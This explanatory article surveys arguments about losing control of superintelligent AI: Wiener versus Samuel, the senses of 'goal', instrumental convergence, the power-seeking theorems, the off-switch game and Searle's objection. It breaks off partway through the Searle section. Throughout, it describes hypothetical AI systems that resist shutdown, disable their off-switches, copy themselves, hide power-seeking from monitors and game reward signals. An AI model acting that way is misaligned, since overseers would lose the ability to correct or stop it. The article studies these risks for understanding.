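# Loss of control over superintelligent AI, and the objection that AI has no goals of its own

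## What superintelligence, control and goals mean in this dispute

Loss of control over superintelligent AI is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems far more capable than people operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or requires extreme sacrifices. Experts disagree about how likely this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 specialists, some consider even human extinction plausible, while others hold that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour first. Another common objection is that a machine wants nothing, so it has no reason to resist or harm the people who run it. The usual replies are that a system can pursue an outcome without feeling anything, and that people can lose control even of a system that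 pursues nothing. Most of these arguments were already in print in 1960.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people found this belief comforting because it seemed to imply that humans could always interfere with a machine they had made.

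Wiener's case rested mainly on speed. Machines act much faster than people over a limited range of tasks, and people may not understand how a machine did something until long after it has finished, when it is too late for criticism to be useful. An off switch does not solve this problem, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand up because the body sends back no information about its position.

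Wiener illustrated this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. In his second example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Both the broom and the factory follow instructions without malice, but too fast or for too long for the person who gave the instructions to correct them. Wiener concluded that people who use such machines had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His gravest example was a learning machine that trains on war games and then decides when to launch weapons. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may find a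 policy that wins the game but destroys the country.

Wiener raised a different worry in the same article. He observed that slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but that the two qualities do not go together. A clever Greek slave, he thought, must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. Unlike the bottle factory example, this comparison appears to credit the machine with a will of its own.

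Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a well-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to show are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

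Samuel and Wiener hardly differed over the facts. Samuel had reported in 1959 that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. The computer started with the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position, but nobody told it how much each feature counted, or even whether it counted for or against. Wiener took such results as proof that learning machines show originality and escape the fully effective control of their makers. Samuel held that the machine had only worked out the consequences of a procedure that a person wrote, in a direction that a person chose.

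Samuel's reply is a fair answer to the comparison with slavery, but it does not address the bottle factory, which ruins its owner by serving the purpose the owner gave it. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", arguing that computers had contributed a great deal to human progress. That was a reasonable judgment of the computers of 1981, but it was little guide to machines that nobody had yet built. Samuel also quotes Wiener as writing in 1952 that the danger of machines lay in human stupidity given material form, not in any independent will. Wiener had therefore once been close to Samuel's view that machines have no will of their own, while still thinking the danger was real.

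### Superintelligence and loss of control

The present dispute concerns systems that would outperform people at nearly everything, not only at particular tasks as Wiener's machines did. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing had already warned that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people, who would feel humbled even if they kept it subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The statistician I. J. Good (1966) argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity, could design better machines than itself and would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

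Superintelligence, now the usual term, means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term familiar in a 2014 book of that name. The definition has to be broad because calculators and chess programs have beaten people in single domains for decades. Wilks, a computer scientist who thought Bostrom's book closer to science fiction than to engineering, accepted that point but doubted the rest of the picture. Wilks argued that very fast arithmetic does not make a calculator intelligent, and that there is no reason to expect gains in speed to become gains in quality. More important for this dispute, the definition describes what a system can do but leaves open what, if anything, it would be trying to do.

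Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. Loss of control occurs when one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They mention an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail. Nobody intended that output, but the case falls well short of loss of control because the developer could still change the system or switch it off. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that some definitions require an AI more intelligent than people and others do not. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control in terms of setting and achieving goals, and holds that people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization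 of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

People can lose control of AI systems in two ways. In active loss of control, the systems evade or oppose human oversight, for instance by concealing what they have done or preventing a shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand decisions to AI systems until oversight no longer works in practice. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe the usual causes of the passive kind as competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions, which become too complex or opaque for anyone to check effectively. For example, a lender might let an AI system approve small loans, then large ones, then set the lending policy. Some years later, it might find that no employee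 could do the work or tell whether it was going well, even though the system had never resisted human control.

The objection that AI has no goals is therefore narrower than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues say active loss of control would require three things: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do so. The objection concerns only the propensity, and it does not apply to passive loss of control. Even active loss of control might not depend on an AI having goals of its own, since a person might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that AI systems ought to be free of it. The objection is strongest against what Uuk and colleagues call power-seeking, in which a system gathers resources and resists interference because doing so helps with almost any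 objective it might have (an instrumental goal). They add that people could also lose control of an AI that is unpredictable and not directed at any goal, though their study excludes that case.

### Three senses of "goal"

How well the objection answers the concern about power-seeking depends on what "goal" means, and people in this dispute use the word in at least three senses. A felt desire is a conscious want, like a person's. A functional goal is whatever makes a system steer towards an outcome despite changing obstacles, whether or not the system feels anything. An assigned objective is the task or score that people give a system, in training or in an instruction.

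A chess program shows the difference. Wiener described the simplest kind of game-playing machine, which gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained or lost, command of the pieces and their mobility. It adds these up for each legal move and plays the move with the highest total.

If a goal is a felt desire, the chess program very probably has no goals, and few people suppose otherwise. To say the same of a more advanced AI system is to make a claim about consciousness. The philosopher John Searle based an argument against AI danger on a claim of this kind. But the chess program is just as hard to beat whether or not it feels anything.

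Taken as a statement about functional goals, the sentence is about behaviour, and anyone can test it by putting obstacles in the program's way. Whenever the opponent blocks an attack, the program finds another move that scores well. Someone who knows nothing about its calculations can predict much of its play by assuming that it is trying to win. In this sense the program does have a goal, but a very narrow one, because its calculations cover only 64 squares and the pieces on them. It will never stop a person from unplugging it, because no legal move affects the plug. The fact that chess programs haven't resisted being unplugged in decades of use therefore offers little reassurance about a system whose calculations include its own power supply. For the same reason, skill at chess is no evidence of a wish to survive.

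If "goals" means assigned objectives, the sentence is false. People built the program to win at chess, and they give nearly every AI system they train some task or score. Samuel would have agreed, since he held that machines have only their assigned objectives and what follows from those objectives by rule.

A system may steer towards something slightly different from what its makers assigned. Wiener's account of the checkers machines of 1960 gives a modest example. Their makers wanted them to win, but most of them steered towards positions with a high weighted score, using the same strategy from start to finish. For most of a game, pursuing a high score also helped them win, and they could beat their own programmers. Once few pieces remained, the main problem became moving into position, which the scoring did not fit as well, and the machines were clumsy at finishing off an opponent they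 had already outplayed. No programmer had asked for this, and the machines had not acquired a will. They played clumsily because the score was a poor stand-in for winning near the end of the game.

Much of the argument over AI goals goes wrong because people switch between these senses of "goal." Some argue that an AI feels nothing and so will not resist being switched off, which treats a lack of felt desire as a lack of functional goals. Others, on the opposite side, assume that a system must pursue whatever result its developers rewarded, to which the checkers endgame is a small counterexample. Writers on AI risk mostly mean the functional sense. Bengio and colleagues, for example, include achieving long-term goals despite obstacles in their list of capabilities relevant to loss of control, and they specify in a note that they define every item by observable outputs and assume nothing about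 consciousness.

### How a language model becomes an agent

The dispute now concerns language models and the agents that developers build from them. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or weight. Developers first collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful material. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. This happens over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Up to this point, the only assigned objective is accurate prediction. The resulting "base model" can continue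 almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet a good assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would.

A second stage, post-training, makes the model useful. Developers train it further on selected examples of good work. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs. Engineers call the score a "reward", but it is a number used to calculate the change in the weights, and the term does not imply that the model feels pleasure. Many recent models also learn in this stage to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer.

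Part of Samuel's description still holds, since people write the training procedure and choose the scores. But in the checkers program, a person also supplied the list of features, and the machine only had to find their weights. A language model's network finds the features too, in far greater numbers. Bengio and colleagues state that developers can neither fully predict nor fully control the behaviour that training produces.

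On its own, a language model turns one piece of text into another and stops. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards an outcome with little step-by-step instruction. Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding software called scaffolding, which connects it to tools such as a web browser, a store of notes and a computer's command line. A user states a task in ordinary language, and the scaffolding passes it to the model along with a description of the tools. The model produces a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffolding runs the command, adds the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model, which produces another command. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished.

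Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why the shop's website rejects some payments. The agent reads the error log, changes a line of code and runs a test. The test fails, so it undoes the change, looks at a different file and tries again. Nobody scripted the second attempt. By the behavioural test applied to the chess program, the agent has a functional goal for as long as the job lasts, and on a long job it has to keep pursuing that goal through hundreds of steps and many failures. Whether the model has any such goal apart from the instruction, or one that outlasts it, is a harder question that this example does not answer. Unlike the chess program, which acts only on a board, the agent acts on files, accounts and servers, the same kinds of things people use to run and monitor it.

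In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but could not carry out multi-day projects independently. By December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, working alone or in large teams. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research.

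## The argument that a superintelligent system would resist human control

The best-known argument for expecting active loss of control does not assume that AI systems are conscious, hostile or afraid of death. It needs only functional goals and great skill at reaching them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed its core between 2008 and 2014, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give a recent version step by step. In outline it has five premises:

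1. People can build superintelligent systems that pursue goals, and probably will.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake.
3. Most final goals are easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gains resources.
4. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so the system's final goal will probably differ from theirs.
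5. If a far more capable system comes into conflict with people, the system wins.

The conclusion is that a superintelligent system would probably resist attempts to switch it off or correct it, and that the attempts would fail.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole set a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also makes each premise conditional on the previous ones in a related argument, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The objection that AI wants nothing challenges the words "pursue goals" in the first premise. Most philosophical critics accept those words and dispute other parts of the argument.

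### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the second premise the orthogonality thesis. The name treats intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, which are orthogonal (at right angles), and Bostrom claims that a system could exist at more or less every point on the graph. A superintelligent system's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach, calculate digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible.

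Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A method of searching for good plans can serve any goal. A chess program with the sign of its score reversed, for instance, would use the same search to look for the surest way to lose. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

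*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes a weaker version of the orthogonality thesis, that few pairings of intelligence and motivation are impossible, from a stronger one, that all pairings are about equally likely. Bostrom defends only the weaker version. It means people can't count on a system becoming benevolent merely because it has become clever. But it gives no reason to expect that developers trying to build something else will end up with a paperclip maximiser. An argument for expecting that has to rest on the difficulty of specifying goals.

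In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. When its defenders say that superintelligent AI would escape human control, they mean general intelligence like that of humans, but greater. When they say that intelligence is compatible with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense but deny that the two can be combined, because a generally intelligent system could also reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do.

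Müller and Cannon also think that purely instrumental intelligence would not be enough to make a system dangerous. Existing Go programs play far better than any person and threaten nobody, because they deal only with the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take into account things outside the game, such as the fact that it runs on a machine people can unplug. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win a war. They then imagine an enormously improved Go program. Defenders of the argument assume it could work out that it cannot win if it is turned off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

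The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could certainly consider the thought that something matters more than winning at Go, but might not accept it. Intelligence also involves rejecting false propositions, and a more intelligent system is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. The program's only standard for what "matters more" is what leads to more wins at Go, and by that standard the claim that something else matters more is false.

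Häggström applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximiser that considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. It compares the two goals using its current one, so it picks whichever would lead to more paperclips. That is nearly always the old goal, so a highly intelligent system can reflect on its goal and still keep it. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changes its goal, and offers 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

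Häggström acknowledges that this reply depends on an assumption about ethics. If objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent system can discover them, and whoever discovers them will act on them, then a superintelligent system would stop maximising paperclips and act morally. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström doubts that all three are true. Even if they are, people might not be safe. If morality required maximising pleasure, for example, the system might replace human brains with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently.

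Häggström's answer shows that the argument need not be invalid, since one system could have general intelligence and keep a harmful goal. It is less convincing as a prediction, because it assumes a single, settled final goal by which the system judges everything else, and people do not obviously have one. Häggström treats people's changes of mind about their goals as a kind of confusion about what they want. But a system trained on human writing might be confused in the same way. Müller and Cannon's account of goals that shift under reflection would then fit it better, though shifting goals are not necessarily safer.

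### Staying on, keeping the goal and gaining resources

Omohundro (2008) began with a chess-playing robot because it seems harmless. Without careful design, he argued, such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In the conference transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". These behaviours would follow from the robot's goal without anyone programming them. For example, it would resist being turned off because it could no longer play chess.

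Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that most people have no drive to fill in their tax returns; they do it because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want. He calls the general pattern instrumental convergence, which means that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same instrumental goals.

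A robot can resist being switched off without fearing it. Suppose a robot scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if it does not, and there is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.8. If it disables the switch, it is certain to finish, but the time and effort lower its score by 0.01, so its expected score is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A robot that picks the action with the highest expected score will therefore disable the switch. The calculation contains no term for survival, and the robot would switch itself off if that were the way to finish the task.

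The result depends on the numbers. If the chance of being switched off were only 0.005, the robot would gain 0.005 and lose 0.01 by disabling the switch, so it would leave the switch alone. The result also depends on what the robot can represent. A blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside its search space. That is true of existing chess programs. Omohundro's robot must also model its own hardware and the people around it, and be able to act on both.

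For similar reasons, a system would have an incentive to keep its goal unchanged. One that aims to make paperclips can predict that it will make fewer of them if engineers give it a different goal. Bostrom considers keeping the goal more basic than survival for software, which can be copied from machine to machine. A system might let one copy of itself be deleted as long as another carries on with the same goal, yet resist a change of goal that leaves every copy running. Omohundro and Bostrom both list exceptions. For instance, a system might adopt a new goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

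Resources are useful for almost any goal, and even a modest goal does not always limit how much a system would use. Bostrom imagines a system told to make exactly 32 paperclips. It could then use more resources to check the count again and again, becoming slightly more certain each time. It would continue for as long as its goal included no penalty for checking. A small penalty for using resources would stop it fairly soon, so the example shows a fault in one kind of design more than a rule about all goals.

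Good intentions may not remove the incentive to resist control either. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers a system whose final goal is human welfare. Such a system has no reason to destroy humanity, since that would defeat its goal. But if it regards the goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, it still has a reason to make sure that people never use their power to override it. It could do so without harming anyone, by influencing the few people who hold that power, so that the power remained formally in place but had no effect.

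### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of Omohundro and Bostrom's argument into mathematics. The paper studies Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state, an agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probabilities of several possible next states. A reward function assigns each state a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

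In a simple example, an agent has two actions. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads to a junction where the agent can choose among three permanent outcomes. Only the long-run reward counts. Nobody knows the agent's rewards, so suppose each of the four end states has a reward drawn at random, independently and from the same range. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown has it one time in four. The other three times, one of the outcomes beyond the junction has it, so avoiding shutdown is best for three quarters of the possible reward functions.

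Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the average reward that an agent could achieve from there across many possible reward functions. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown gives an average of 1/2, because the agent must accept the reward assigned to that state. At the junction it can choose the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. In general the best of *n* such draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so each further option adds power, but less than the one before. Survival matters in this calculation only because it leaves the agent more options.

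Their proof does not need random draws. Any four different rewards, say 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be arranged among the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other 18 it is better to go to the junction. Turner and colleagues prove versions of this for much larger worlds with the right symmetries, where the states reachable by one action include a copy of those reachable by another. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, if going left means immediate death and going right leaves thousands of possible futures open, going right is better under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

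"Most" in the theorem refers to ways of assigning a given set of rewards to states, not to the systems that people will build. Turner and colleagues point out that some assignments are more likely than others and that designers usually try to choose a good one. In the small case, a designer who wants the agent to shut down can assign the reward of 10 to shutdown. But Turner and colleagues add that in a complicated world, it may be hard to find a useful reward function that avoids the problem.

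"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also notes that its theorems cover only optimal policies in finite worlds, while even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complex settings. Nor do the theorems establish when seeking power takes power away from others, and the small case has only one agent.

Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extended the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár argued in 2023 that an agent which learns some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. As Clark notes, this is still a mathematical argument, and it assumes that training gives the agent such a goal.

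Turner himself became more cautious about what such results imply. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that a trained network need not aim at reward. If so, counting reward functions is a poor way to estimate what trained networks will do. He has since warned against using the original theorem as evidence about real systems, which seriously limits a result that writers on AI risk have often cited as proof. The theorem does answer the charge that people expect machines to avoid shutdown only because they imagine machines to be like themselves, since it derives the tendency from a count of options. It does not show how often training produces the kind of agent it describes.

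### From a useful means to a likely act

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested instrumental convergence with decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. He asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. According to Clark, who quotes the 2024 paper, Gallow found some bias towards keeping desires unchanged and towards options that leave more choices open later. He found no bias towards survival itself, and concluded that the agent had no more than an even chance of choosing to promote its own survival.

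Clark replies that randomness is irrelevant. If a goal takes time and needs the system to keep running, an early shutdown lowers the chance of reaching it, whatever other goals the system could have had. Clark and Gallow can both be right, because a randomly chosen desire may be satisfied just as well when the agent is gone, while the tasks that people give to agents mostly require the agent to finish them. Gallow's result therefore weakens the claim that nearly any mind would protect itself, but it is less reassuring about a system with a long task. Clark concedes that knowing an incentive exists, without knowing its size, is not enough to predict behaviour.

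Thorstad, also a philosopher, develops this distinction between incentive and behaviour by separating three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument needs the third claim. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A system can likewise have several goals and find power useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it.

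His point can be added to the robot's calculation as a penalty of 0.25 for tampering with its switch. Disabling the switch now yields 0.99 − 0.25 = 0.74, less than the 0.8 from leaving it alone, so the robot leaves it alone. Any penalty above 0.19 would be enough. But if the task were worth 100 and disabling the switch still subtracted only 0.01, tampering would gain almost 20, and a penalty of 0.25 would not change the robot's choice. Thorstad calls a related danger "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs the badness of disempowering people. He accepts that this would be dangerous but sees no good argument that developers will build such agents.

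In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to identify what is true in the original idea. He uses decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events form paths that each end in an outcome. Like most writers on the subject, he assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning its average score weighted by probability. It is disputed whether capable systems must have preferences consistent enough for that. Tarsney finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several precise senses.

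Its value for prediction is more limited, because many options cannot be ranked by power. Suppose one door leads to outcomes A and B and another to C and D. Neither gives more power regardless of the agent's goal, so an observer has to know what the agent wants to guess which door it will choose. Ranking becomes easier as one option approaches absolute power, because a door that leads to almost any outcome the agent might choose is attractive for almost any goal. Tarsney's result is awkward for both sides because it gives little help in predicting the small choices of present agents and more in predicting the behavior of a superintelligent system with a real chance of taking over, where nobody can run an experiment in advance.

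### Specifying what people want, and the off-switch game

If a system's goals exactly matched what people want, including that it be corrected when it is wrong, its skill at pursuing them would be an advantage. Swoboda and colleagues compare the difficulty of specifying such goals to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Norbert Wiener's bottle factory had the same fault. In a more extreme example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Thorstad quotes, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible induces tumours in every living person because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

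Small versions of this problem have occurred in practice. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head so that it could not see any. Researchers wanted another system to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it based on the height of the red block's bottom face. It learned to flip the red block over instead, which raised that face.

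Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about superintelligence from such cases, because those systems received their goals as simple formulas, whereas people can tell a language model what they want in ordinary words. The model can then interpret the request using what it has learned about morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure. It answered no and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that developers no longer have to write human values as a formula, but weaker evidence about what a system would do, because a system can accurately describe what people want and still pursue something else.

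One proposal is to leave the system uncertain about its goal instead of trying to specify the goal exactly. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley considered a robot that aims at whatever a person values but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person knows what is good, their decision gives the robot information it lacks, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch working.

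Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who never makes mistakes, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than acting at once. In this setting the robot keeps the switch because doing so gives the higher expected score, which is also why the earlier robot disabled it.

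People do make mistakes, however. Let *e* be the probability that the person decides wrongly, whether the action is good or bad. Good actions then go ahead only with probability 1 − *e*, and bad ones go ahead with probability *e*:

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

With an error rate of 0.1, deferring is worth 5, compared with 2 for ignoring the person. At an error rate of 0.4, both are worth 2. Above that rate, ignoring the person is worth more by the robot's own estimate.

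Whether the robot gains by deferring also depends on its confidence. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the action being good, where *p* is at least one half, and let *e* be the person's error rate. Acting at once is worth 10 × (2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10 × (*p* − *e*), so deferring is better by 10 × (1 − *p* − *e*). The robot therefore gains by deferring only if the person's error rate is lower than the chance that the robot itself is wrong. At 60 per cent confidence, it gains if the person errs less than 40 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent confidence, the person must err less than 1 per cent of the time, which few people could manage on hard questions.

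A robot that learns a great deal about human values may therefore lose its reason to defer. That may be acceptable if its confidence is justified, but if it is confidently wrong, the off switch fails in exactly the situation for which people installed it. Clark limits the result to agents that are uncertain about their objectives, and then only if their uncertainty is well calibrated and people choose rationally enough. The result also depends on the assumption that engineers have already made the robot aim at what the person values. The game is still a counterexample to the idea that every system that pursues goals competently must resist being switched off.

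### Who would win, and whether people could check first

Several critics accept that a system might have a reason to resist but deny that it would succeed. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice such a threat and turn the computers off. By 2023 he saw AI as an existential risk himself, mainly through misuse. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and colleagues observed that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, and will until the whole economy is automated.

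Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligent system would expect people to try to switch it off. It could copy itself to other machines beforehand, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. A superintelligent system is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it would presumably be better at planning its escape. But a more capable side can still lose if it starts from a bad enough position. A chess grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks may lose to a decent club player, and a system's starting position depends on the access that people have given it. A few defences set up early may be worth more than any amount of cleverness later. Swoboda and colleagues think it more promising to intervene before superintelligence exists, although they doubt that rival companies would agree on when to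 stop.

*Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) argues that Bostrom conflates two claims. The first is that people could do little to stop a superintelligent system that set out to destroy humanity. The second is that progress in AI is likely to produce such a system. Agar thinks Bostrom's scenarios support only the first. He expects AI to gain the ability to act in the world gradually, so early agents with bad goals will be clumsy and easy to catch. If a cleaning robot started ramming people, its makers would fix it. If a computer assigned to study cancer started trying to cause it instead, researchers would notice when it recommended tobacco and sunbeds.

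Agar was right that capable agents would not appear overnight. Language-model agents were obviously clumsy for several years, and developers corrected many of their faults in that time. But he expected programmers to find and rewrite the faulty lines of code, and a language model has no such lines. Developers mostly correct it through further training, and they can only score what they notice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how this could go wrong. Seeking power often helps a system produce results that earn a high score. If developers penalise power-seeking only when they see it, training may favour systems that seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching.

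Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that no general procedure can determine in advance whether a system is dangerous. Their argument relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input.

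A perfect harm checker would take any program and its input and always report correctly whether running it would harm people. No such checker can exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. For any program P and input *x*, one could write a new program that first runs P on *x*, sealed off so that this step can harm nobody, and then does something harmful if P stops. The new program would cause harm if and only if P stops, so the checker's report on it would reveal whether P stops.

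The proof makes no assumption about goals, so it applies equally to a system that has none. But it shows only that no checker can give the right answer for every possible program. Checking a particular program may still be possible. For example, no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops, yet anyone can see that a program which adds two numbers and prints the sum will stop. A checker may also answer "safe", "unsafe" or "cannot tell", and its owners can refuse to run anything it does not pass as safe. They would reject many harmless programs, but this is consistent with the theorem. They could also limit a program's running time and memory, which rules out the endless computations the proof depends on.

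Engineers already prove useful facts about particular programs despite similar theorems. A large AI system is much harder to verify, because nobody has a precise definition of harm to check it against, and its behaviour depends on billions of learned weights rather than on instructions written by a person. These obstacles are independent of the halting problem, and better methods might reduce them.

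## The objection that a machine without consciousness has no motives

The philosopher John Searle rejected the first step of the argument for active loss of control, the idea that a computer could pursue anything. In *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books in October 2014, he wrote that the prospect of superintelligent computers killing people by themselves "is not a real danger". He argued that a computer has no beliefs, desires or motivations. His argument relied on a thought experiment he had published in 1980 and on a distinction between two kinds of fact.

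### Searle's case, and Brooks's

In the thought experiment known as the Chinese room, Searle imagines himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book. He knows no Chinese. People outside hand in small bunches of symbols, and he uses the rule book to work out which bunches to hand back. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are questions, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. If somebody asks for his favourite colour, he may reply that it is blue but that he also likes green, without knowing that the question was about colours. The rule book represents a computer program, and Searle represents the computer. He can carry out the whole program without understanding any Chinese, so he concludes that carrying out a program is not enough for understanding.

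According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle meant to show conclusively that digital computers can't think or understand language. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he claimed more cautiously that running a program does not by itself guarantee any mental contents. He denied having said that a computer can't be conscious or that only neurons can produce a mind.

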